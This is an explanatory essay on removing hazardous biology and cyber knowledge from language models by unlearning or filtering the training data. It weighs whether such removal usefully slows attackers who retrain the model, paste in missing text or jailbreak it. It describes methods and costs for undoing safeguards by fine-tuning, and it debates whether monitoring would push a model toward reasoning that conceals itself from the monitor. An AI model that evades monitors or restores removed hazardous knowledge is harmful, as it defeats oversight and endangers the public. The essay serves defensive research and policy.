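# Removing Knowledge from AI Models to Slow Attackers Rather Than Stop Them

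## What knowledge removal is and how removed knowledge comes back

Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave an artificial intelligence model without a chosen body of knowledge, such as the virology that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly do this either by keeping the relevant text out of the training data or by altering a finished model until it no longer shows the knowledge. Both methods make the model less useful to a would-be attacker, but a person with a copy of the model and enough determination can eventually restore what is missing. Researchers disagree about how much that matters.

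A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Training sets these numbers. During pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller, more specialised set of text, such as sample conversations that train the model to act as an assistant. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Developers have found it hard to remove that knowledge afterwards.

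### Unlearning in a finished model

Post-training unlearning means changing the weights of a finished model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The idea comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data as well. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still very much up for debate. A model doesn't keep a person's details in a row that can be deleted, as a database does, and nobody can point to the weights that hold them. The clean solution is to train a new model from scratch without the data, but that is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods aim for a similar result with less computation.

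Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put the goal formally. Let p* be the distribution of outputs from a model retrained without the unwanted data. Unlearning seeks a model whose own output distribution is as close to p* as possible. To get there, a developer usually collects two bodies of text: a forget set, with examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, with examples of what should survive. Fine-tuning then minimises a combined loss,

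L = L_f + λL_r

where L_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, L_r falls as it gets better on the retain set, and λ fixes how much weight the second aim receives. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, L_f is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so that each step makes the forget set less probable. Used alone, gradient ascent tends to damage the whole model, which is why the retain term is there. A different technique, representation misdirection, works on the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text. It pushes those values towards noise when the text is hazardous and holds them near their original level when the text is benign.

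Ren and colleagues classify these methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or only suppress it. Removal-intended methods, such as gradient ascent, aim to eliminate the knowledge from the model. Suppression-intended methods, such as representation misdirection, change only the model's behaviour and accept that it may still encode the knowledge. However, a method intended to remove knowledge may not succeed in doing so. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that methods based on fine-tuning typically mask a capability and leave most of the underlying mechanisms in place.

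Unlearning is also harder for safety than for privacy. A person's records can be listed, at least in principle, but a model's ability to plan a chemical synthesis comes from patterns across a great many documents, most of them innocent. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) observes that a convenient forget set can easily omit some of the contributing sources. The forget set is therefore only a sample of the field the developer wants to remove, and unlearning has to generalise from it.

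### Filtering the training data

Pretraining data filtering acts earlier, by removing chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it directly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology that first checks every document against a list of several thousand specialist terms. Most documents contain fewer than two of the terms and are kept. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the unwanted subject matter, which discards any document that scores above a threshold. The two-stage procedure added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. For the main pretraining data, they skipped the classifier and dropped everything that the word list caught, about 8 percent of documents, many of them harmless.

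That last choice involves a trade-off. A loose filter lets dangerous text through, while a strict one discards useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats this problem as inevitable for the method. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run. Most leading developers nonetheless do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Outsiders know little about it. In a blog post accompanying *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, the research group EleutherAI complained that no company had described its filtering methods or measured their effect on a model's capabilities.

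The two families overlap somewhat. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the training data and then alternates ordinary pretraining with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject, which suppresses that knowledge while the model is still learning.

### Why refusal was not enough

Developers already fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearned models would be safer "even if they are jailbroken", because they would lack the knowledge a malicious user wanted. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that never refuses a question about bombs but has no knowledge of how to make one, so its answers are of little use.

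The argument became more urgent as models improved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new releases in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Removal can deprive legitimate users of knowledge they need, a problem that refusal mostly avoids. Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that vaccine researchers and network defenders need it too. Li and colleagues found that their method, a form of representation misdirection, also removed much of the model's ability to answer ordinary questions about virology and computer security. They suggested serving the unlearned model to the public and the complete one to vetted professionals, which is only possible if the developer controls who can use each model.

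### WMDP and the use of harmless proxies

Researchers usually test whether removal has worked with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), about 1,270 of the questions cover biology, 1,990 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions by working through the stages of an attack and asking what a person would need to know at each. The project cost more than $200,000.

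WMDP's questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to dangerous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it. They leave out actual weapon instructions because publishing those would help attackers. The paper describes three levels of knowledge. The lowest is textbook biology, which a model should keep, and the highest includes instructions for producing smallpox. WMDP tests the middle level, such as expert virology and techniques for reconstructing viruses, on the theory that a model without this knowledge will not be able to provide the highest level either.

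Li and colleagues tested this theory privately on 122 biology questions that they had withdrawn during development as too sensitive to publish. Unlearning aimed at the public material lowered scores on the private questions to a similar degree. That is decent evidence that the proxy tracks more hazardous knowledge, although both tests measure only the ability to pick an answer from four, not the ability to carry anything out. Low WMDP scores are also easier to interpret than high ones, because a model that does badly probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would want, while a model that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

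Proxies also let researchers publish their data, models and attempts to reverse the removal, because the material is not dangerous in itself. Much of what outsiders know about recovering removed knowledge comes from experiments on proxies.

### Three ways back

Removed knowledge can return through relearning, through the prompt, or through inference. In relearning, further fine-tuning restores the knowledge, on purpose or by accident. A user can also paste the missing material into the prompt, or connect the model to a search tool that finds it, and the model can then use it without any change to its weights. In inference, the model reconstructs the missing knowledge from related knowledge that the developer kept.

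A model can relearn knowledge by accident when that knowledge was hidden rather than eliminated. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which a little fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text brought unlearned knowledge back. Such text cannot have taught the model any virology, so it must have disrupted whatever was suppressing the virology the model already knew. A model trained on well-filtered data has much less hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker who wants to retrain it generally has to find text that teaches the subject first.

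Filtering the training data gives no such advantage when a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has the concepts of cat, big, striped and galloping. A big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer removes every trace of tigers, the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras and "cat" for cats, so a user can reintroduce tigers with a one-line definition. The same is true of a model that should help with school chemistry essays but know nothing about explosives. This problem affects every form of removal, because no unlearning method can do better than never having trained on tigers. The paper concludes that developers will also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

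Sometimes the user doesn't even have to supply the definition. Barez and colleagues describe a model rebuilding security exploits from basic programming concepts that no one would think to delete. As developers give models memory, document stores and web access, the models may also retrieve the missing text without an attacker typing it in. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that a successful test of the model alone does not show that the knowledge is absent from the system built around it.

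### Open-weight and hosted models

How easily an attacker can recover removed knowledge in these ways depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it only through a website or programming interface.

The developer of a hosted model can still control it after release. It can screen prompts and answers with classifiers, check who its customers are, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare a hosted model and an open-weight model, both from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month when Casper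 and colleagues were writing. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. A developer can publish safety filters alongside open weights, but users can leave them switched off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats safeguards at the point of use as largely unavailable after an open-weight release.

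For a hosted model, removal is one of several layers of defence. If a user pastes the missing knowledge into a prompt, the developer's classifiers can still block it. A customer can train the knowledge back into the model only if the company offers fine-tuning, and even then, as Li and colleagues point out, the company can apply unlearning again before deploying the customer's version. With an open-weight model, the attacker works in private, with as many attempts as time and hardware allow, and the defence depends mostly on what the weights contain. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not deal with relearning in this setting. The problem cannot wait, because the most advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best proprietary ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

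Few researchers now promise that removal from an open-weight model will last. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". EleutherAI hopes removal will hold against people who are short of data, but does not expect it to withstand an unlimited supply. These researchers want residual friction, the extra effort, money, data, skill and time that an attacker needs because the model lacked the knowledge to begin with. Because removal can be undone, Shumailov and colleagues ask whether unlearning on its own is "even a worthwhile pursuit" for controlling dangerous knowledge. It remains an open question whether reversible removal should count as a failure or as a useful way to slow attackers.

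## The case for removal that only slows attackers down

Supporters of removal accept that attackers can undo it, so they focus on how much time and effort that takes. They make four arguments. First, most potential attackers have little skill, so even a modest barrier stops many of them. Second, an attack takes many steps, and making one step harder lowers the chance of finishing. Third, removal works alongside other defences that have different weaknesses. Fourth, delay itself is useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. Each argument has its own assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

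### The work factor

People in computer security have long judged a protection by how hard it is to defeat. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for secure systems and discussed two more from physical security. One of these, the work factor, is to compare the effort of getting around a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example is a password of four letters, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. Someone who takes five seconds to type each guess at a terminal needs about 26 days to try them all, so the password may be good enough against that attacker. A computer that tries a million passwords a second needs less than half a second, so the password gives almost no protection against an attacker who has one.

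Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the principle applied only imperfectly to computers. Guessing a password is a systematic search, so anyone can calculate how much work it takes. Attackers get past many other protections by waiting for the hardware to fail or hunting for a mistake in the software, and it is very hard to estimate how long either will take. Saltzer and Schroeder also said features that prevent accidents but that a user can deliberately bypass have "little value in providing protection".

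Researchers can measure how much fine-tuning a known method needs to restore a model's score on WMDP after knowledge removal. They can't calculate how long it will be before someone finds a method that needs less, and a developer who has published the weights can't patch the copies when that happens.

Smith (2012) reviewed what had become of the 1975 list and found that most security analysts had nonetheless come to accept the work factor, which was still the main reason for demanding complex passwords and larger encryption keys. The field had also learned enough about other kinds of attack to apply the idea to them. However, Smith warns that the effort required for different attacks, such as guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server, often can't be compared directly. Someone who wants removed knowledge can also choose between very different routes, such as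 retraining the model, pasting scientific papers into the prompt, or downloading another model. The work factor that matters is the effort required by whichever route is easiest for that person, which may not be the one researchers have measured.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) build this reasoning into their method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their training algorithm repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model's weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. They test the resulting model against attackers with limited budgets, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. They assume that no attacker will spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost, because anyone who could afford that could train a model without safeguards. The cost of training a comparable model from scratch is therefore an upper limit on what a safeguard can make an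 attacker spend. In practice the limit is often lower, since an attacker may find another open-weight model that still has the knowledge.

### Most potential attackers have little skill

To retrain a model, an attacker has to find suitable text, prepare it, rent or buy processors, run the fine-tuning, and check that the knowledge has returned. A person who can only type questions into a chat window can't do this without help. If most of the people who might misuse a model are like that, removal can stop most of them even if it doesn't stop any competent engineers.

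*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), a study of biological risk, also assumes that the power of potential attackers follows a power law, with weak actors very common and strong ones very rare.

Claims about *Deep Ignorance* have sometimes been bolder. In a University of Oxford press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper, one of the researchers, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Taken literally, that would mean filtering stops attackers altogether. This is hard to reconcile with later work on open-weight models, in which Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. The claim is also limited by the attacks the press release describes, which used up to 25,000 papers on biological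 threats. A more defensible reading is that filtering forces an attacker to collect a large set of specialist papers and run a long training job, and that few people can do both.

Excluding unskilled people is worthwhile only if some of them would otherwise have done serious harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports that experts disagree about this, particularly for people acting alone. It offers a simple model for estimating risk from capability test results. It considers what would happen if AI systems raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also enabled them to plan attacks. Supporters of removal can apply the same reasoning in reverse. A model without the knowledge should bring fewer graduates up to that level, and the benefit depends on how many of those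 excluded would have attempted an attack.

The argument also assumes that each attacker has to overcome the barrier personally. But AI coding assistants can now do much of the fine-tuning for a beginner, and a skilled person who restores the knowledge can pass the model on to people with no skill.

### An attack is a chain of steps

Someone who wants to cause a biological disaster has to do much more than learn some virology. They must form a plan, obtain materials, produce the agent, and release it. Sandberg and Nelson represent such a project as a chain of N steps, all of which the actor has to pass. If an actor of power x has a chance s_i(x) of passing step i, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole project is

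P(x) = s₁(x) × s₂(x) × … × s_N(x)

Because the chances of success at each step multiply, lowering one of them lowers the overall chance by the same proportion. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If removal halves the chance at one step, the overall chance falls to about 1.6 percent. Removal doesn't have to stop the attacker by itself, because most attempts would fail at another step anyway.

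The model also gives a reason to expect that a modest barrier would affect weak actors most. Sandberg and Nelson make each s_i a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for actors much too weak for the step, close to one for actors who find it easy, and steep in between. A common example is s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(x−d)), where x is the actor's power and d is the difficulty of the step. If an actor's power is one unit below the difficulty, making the step one unit harder cuts the chance of success from 27 percent to 12 percent. If the actor's power is four units above the difficulty, the same change cuts the chance from 98 percent to 95 percent.

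The same mathematics also limits how much removal can achieve. Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack did occur, it would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. Weak actors rarely complete a long series of steps. As the number of steps falls, however, they quickly become the more likely source.

An invented example shows how the benefit of removal depends on the number of steps in an attack. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 30 percent chance of completing each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90 percent chance. On average, about 27 weak actors and 7 strong ones would succeed at a three-step attack, compared with about 2 and 6 at a five-step attack. If removal halves the weak actors' chance at one step and doesn't affect the strong actors, the expected number of successful attacks falls by 39 percent with three steps but only 15 percent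 with five. Removal therefore does the most good where there are few other obstacles. An AI model that guides novices through steps they could not otherwise manage in effect reduces the number of steps they face, and removing the knowledge restores one.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the most difficult step is then the main constraint on actors. Making a step slightly harder won't stop an attacker who clears it easily, and it makes no difference to one who was certain to fail at another step. The argument from the chain is therefore strong only if the removed knowledge concerns a step that attackers find hard.

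*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that the hardest step in making the most catastrophic weapons is finding out whether a new organism will spread in the real world. That depends mostly on the hosts and the environment, which are far more complex than the organism, so nobody can calculate the answer from the design. The designer has to test the organism in the population it is meant to spread through, or in something very similar. Montague estimates, from reasoning rather than measurement, that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones. AI does little to make it easier because the data has to be collected from the outside world. Montague concludes that poorly resourced attackers cannot build a new agent capable of global catastrophe, and that governments should focus on detecting large weapons programmes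 instead of restricting access for large numbers of people.

If this is right, removing virology from a model adds little protection against newly designed pandemics, at least from amateurs. Removal could help more with pathogens that exist in nature or once did, since they are known to spread. Montague treats smallpox as the main exception, because an attacker could plausibly obtain it only by synthesis. Even then, Montague expects that an outbreak could probably be contained, given existing vaccines and knowledge of the disease.

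### One layer among several

Removal can be one of several obstacles to an attacker. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends first working out the steps that lead to biological harm and then choosing policies that intervene throughout that process. The report notes that pathogens and toxins can cause harm without AI, so defences outside the model are necessary anyway.

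Security engineers call this defence in depth. Smith defines it as building a system with independent layers, so that an attacker has to defeat several of them. Safety researchers often picture the layers as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which an attacker can get through only where the holes line up. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) state in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that the combination is stronger than any single defence if the layers fail in different ways. Suppose that three layers each stop half of all attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in eight succeeds. If a single technique defeats all three layers whenever it defeats one, half of the attempts succeed, the same as with one layer.

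The layers of defense around a hosted model fail in different ways, so classifiers can still block a prompt that gets around removal. An open-weight model's layers are much less independent, because users don't have to run the classifiers and fine-tuning can undo both refusal and removal. The remaining independent layers are mostly outside the model, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order.

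Qian and colleagues found a similar shared weakness in unlearning. When an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on part of the removed material, much of the rest often comes back too. They hypothesize that ordinary unlearning creates one mechanism that suppresses everything, so disabling it for one part disables it for all. They divide the material into parts A, B and C and unlearn it in stages, suppressing first A, then A and B, then all three, while deliberately preserving the remaining parts at each stage. If this creates separate mechanisms, retraining on B should leave the one that covers only A in place.

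In a simple classification task, retraining on one of two parts restored accuracy on the other to 93 percent after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30 percent after the staged version. The staged approach also made language models more resistant, but for one of the main methods, the protection depended largely on where the attacker started. An attacker who started with A could recover more of B and C than one who started with C could recover of A and B. Fine-tuning on ordinary text also bypassed more of the protection than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. The experiments support the idea that separate barriers help, but they also show that barriers are hard to keep separate when they are all stored in the same weights.

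Some unlearning researchers argue that removal could make monitoring more effective. They were responding to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will work out whatever is missing. To do that, the model would probably have to reason longer and more explicitly, or use outside tools, and both give a monitor more to detect. The researchers also expect a period when models are dangerous enough to justify unlearning but cannot yet reconstruct what was removed. Some details, such as the security arrangements at a particular data centre, may be hard to reconstruct however capable the model is.

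A critic answered that stopping a model whenever it reasons about a forbidden subject would eventually favour reasoning that escapes the monitor, whether by luck or concealment. One of the researchers doubted this would happen unless the developer also used the monitor's results to train the model. Both views depend on the model reasoning in text that someone reads. A company can arrange that for a model it hosts, but not for an open-weight model that an attacker runs at home.

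Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that some imperfect protections can also reveal a break-in. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet won't keep a thief out, but the owner will find the damage and know that someone has seen the papers. They doubted that computers could provide such evidence reliably, because a clever intruder can erase it. Removing knowledge from an open-weight model provides even less evidence, since the developer has nothing to inspect.

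### Delay gives defenders time

The last argument applies even if every attacker eventually succeeds. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner observes that once developers reach a given level of AI capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Trying to keep a fixed capability from everyone indefinitely, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, therefore becomes more invasive and less effective every year.

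Toner would instead treat the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For biology, preparation might include screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease surveillance. For computer security, it might mean helping critical infrastructure operators rework their practices and building the newest AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them. Toner offers these as a sketch, not as expert recommendations.

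*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly calls for more attention to adaptation, to complement measures that change what AI systems can do. Removal is one of those measures, and on this view its main value may be the time it gives society to adapt.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is better forecasting, including trials that measure how much current models help people make biological weapons. The other is limited delay, which Toner calls "precautionary friction". Toner's example is the existing practice of keeping the most advanced models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Removal could similarly delay access to knowledge of a single subject. A developer could release a model's other abilities now, and the dangerous knowledge would become available later. If vetted professionals could use the complete version in the meantime, as Li and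 colleagues suggested, they would also have a head start on attackers.

The extra time ends as soon as somebody restores the knowledge and shares the result, or another developer releases an equally capable model that still has it. The second may happen soon, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. A developer that removes knowledge can gain little time if its competitors leave it in.

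Toner also describes conditions in which the buffer would be too short. AI might advance so quickly that society faces several new threats at once. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or a cheap way to restore removed knowledge in every copy that people had already downloaded. Some preparations might also be too difficult to finish in time. A delay of a few months could be enough for a government to buy and store masks, but could make little difference to overhauling the computer security of a country's power companies, which may take years.

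## The case that the added effort is negligible for motivated attackers

Critics of removal agree that it adds work for an attacker, but they doubt that the added work changes what a determined person does. They raise five separate objections, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others. For example, retraining a model might be expensive, but an attacker who can find the same knowledge on the internet doesn't need to do it.

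### Whoever can fine-tune can fine-tune for longer

Researchers usually state the strength of a safeguard as the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. Steps are cheap for anyone who can run them at all. Splitting an attacker's cost into parts shows why this matters:

C = F + D + vn

Here F is the fixed cost of learning to fine-tune and getting the hardware and software to work, D is the cost of finding and preparing suitable text, v is the price of one step, and n is the number of steps. A more resistant model raises n, but if v is tiny, C barely increases.

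Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in processor time, or half a cent a step. Suppose an attacker already has the training text and setup takes $2,000 worth of effort. The total cost is then $2,000.50 to defeat a safeguard that lasts 100 steps and $2,050 to defeat one that lasts 10,000. The second safeguard is a hundred times stronger on the usual measure, but it makes the attack about 2.5 percent more expensive.

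Supporters of removal concede much of this. O'Brien and colleagues say that a few thousand extra training steps cost very little. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, are unsure whether anyone can make models resistant enough to matter, since thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Unlearning does worse. Its developers often report that a model withstands thousands of training examples, but even the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

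Defenders mainly answer that the real barrier is D, the cost of the text, because good specialist text may be hard to find or write. Maiwald and colleagues leave this cost out of their estimate and note that some attackers may also lack the skill to fine-tune. Leaving it out is reasonable for the protein sequences they studied, since most are in public databases, but less so for practical laboratory advice. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data is.

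Defenders can also point out that recovery gets more expensive as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of protein sequences without viral proteins, then restored the lost performance at a cost that rose with model size, to just under $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters (another word for weights). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* likewise found that filtering became more effective at larger scales. The biggest open-weight models are far larger than any of these. According to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. If cost rose only in proportion to size, $80 would become $80,000. That is a guess about models a thousand times larger than those tested, and an attacker may be content with a smaller model, but it suggests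 that the cheapest results come from the easiest cases.

Better methods might raise n by more than filtering does. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters. Filtering the subject and also suppressing it during pretraining made it substantially harder to restore than filtering alone did. But if v stays at a fraction of a cent, even a large improvement in n may not hinder an attacker who already has the text.

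The objection also overlooks attackers who have not already put in the effort F. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards, and anyone can download the results without fine-tuning anything. A downloaded model that never refuses still lacks any knowledge its developer removed, so removal adds all of F and D for the person who downloads it, at least until someone shares a copy with the knowledge restored.

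### The capable attackers are the ones who get through

In judging whether removal works, critics consider only the people who could complete an attack, while supporters of removal tend to include everyone who might attempt one. Critics argue that a group with the patience, money and technical confidence to produce a pathogen or break into a power company could also retrain a model, or hire someone who can. On this view, removal mainly stops people who would have failed later anyway.

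The number of attacks that removal prevents depends on how many of the people who can do the laboratory work can also fine-tune a model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 would-be attackers could manage the laboratory work. If one person in ten can fine-tune a model, regardless of laboratory skill, removal stops about 18 of the 20. If 16 of the 20 can fine-tune, it stops only 4. In either case removal keeps the knowledge from most of the 1,000, so the number of people it deters is a poor measure of the number of attacks it prevents.

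Defenders can reply that being skilled in biology doesn't make someone skilled in machine learning. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black agree in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that undoing the filtering of biological models has until now taken time, skill and experience in computational biology, but they expect coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, to change this. A safeguard that relies on fine-tuning being difficult "might collapse once LLM agents make it easy", in which case all 20 people in the invented group would get through.

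A different reply is that capable people may not be so rare. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and it draws on the roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience that they and their co-authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio have. If they are right, many more than 20 of the 1,000 could succeed with good guidance, and a modest barrier might stop plenty of them. That strengthens the case for removal while it works, but also makes its failure more harmful.

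### The knowledge is available elsewhere

Removing virology from one model leaves it in textbooks, journals and other models. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say in *AI safety is not a model property* that the information a bioterrorist would want about creating pathogens is already easy to find online. An attacker can also give the filtered model a search tool and have it find the information.

A capable model may be able to work out removed knowledge from general science, without looking it up. When O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, one reader asked whether the researchers had tried indirect requests, which describe the effect an attacker wants without naming a weapon. The reader thought the only sure way to stop a model from working out the answer was to cripple its knowledge of chemistry or its reasoning, and that a weak model's failure to do so gave little reassurance about stronger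 models.

Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained that the company had decided the approach was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons, partly because narrow filtering had relatively small effects. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing much of the biology and chemistry that scientists need. Wei also expected learned knowledge to matter less as models did more of their own research. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's responses.

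One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers thought this account had too little detail to settle much. Wei had not said how carefully Anthropic built its filters, whether it replaced the discarded documents with harmless biology, what kind of tests it used, or whether it ran the experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones. The researcher added that Anthropic can choose classifiers over filters only because it hosts its models. A poor filter may still be the best protection available to the developer of an open-weight model.

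A model with access to a library also may not know what to look for in it. Casper and colleagues observe that experts find answers on the web more effectively than other people do, and suggest that the same may be true of models. A model that knows no virology might choose worse search terms, trust worse papers and miss important details. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models when they wrote.

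If everything useful to attackers is already online and easy to use, then an unfiltered model adds no danger either, and it doesn't matter whether its knowledge is removed. The objection counts against removal only if models do help attackers but their stored knowledge contributes little to that help. Uplift trials provide more evidence about whether models help attackers than about how much their stored knowledge contributes.

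### Safety depends on context the model lacks

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, object to the whole project of making models safe against misuse, because whether an answer does harm depends on how someone uses it, and the model usually lacks that information. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent message lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never gives the model, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all.

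They see the same pattern in biology. Most of what an attacker would ask about obtaining materials or growing cells is general laboratory science, so to guarantee that it never helped an attacker, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Trying to build safety into the model therefore misses real misuse and also turns away innocent users.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences at what they call attack surfaces, the places where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. They would judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond existing models and other technology, given current defences. An analysis they contributed to found that this risk was low for open models used to find software vulnerabilities and substantial for models used to make sexual images of people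 without their consent. Those findings date from early 2024 or before, when models were much weaker at hacking. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a developer that finds one it can't fix has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

They still see some use in work on models. They think developers should train models to refuse to produce outputs that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children.

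The essay is mainly about refusal, and only part of it applies to removal. Refusing well requires judging what a user intends, which is difficult when context is missing. Removal avoids that problem because it requires no such judgement, but a model without virology knowledge is as unhelpful to a vaccine researcher as to an attacker. Removal also suits some subjects better than others. Phishing requires nothing more specialised than the ability to write a plausible email, so there is no separate body of knowledge to remove. Expert virology is much easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, although the boundary is still blurred.

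Defenders of filtering can also argue that protecting attack surfaces takes time and money. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society. Righetti and colleagues largely share their priorities for biology, but want outside defences in addition to safeguards in the models. They recommend compulsory screening of DNA orders and tighter control of datasets on dangerous pathogens, which would be harder for a coding agent to get around than a data filter. Maiwald and colleagues similarly suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. A leaky filter may be more useful before such measures are in place than afterwards.

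### A weak barrier can encourage riskier releases

The remaining objection is that removal could do harm by giving people a false sense of security. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. If a developer releases a model because it was filtered, the right comparison is between releasing the filtered model and not releasing the model at all.

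A little arithmetic shows when removal would backfire. Let p be the chance that a developer releases a model without removal, q the chance that it does so with removal, and s the share of the expected harm that removal prevents. Removal increases the expected harm if

q(1 − s) > p

Suppose that removal prevents 30 percent of the harm a released model would cause but raises the chance of release from 50 to 80 percent. Expected harm then rises by 12 percent, because 0.8 × 0.7 is 0.56, compared with 0.5 without removal. If the developer would have released the model anyway, removal can't increase expected harm by making release more likely.

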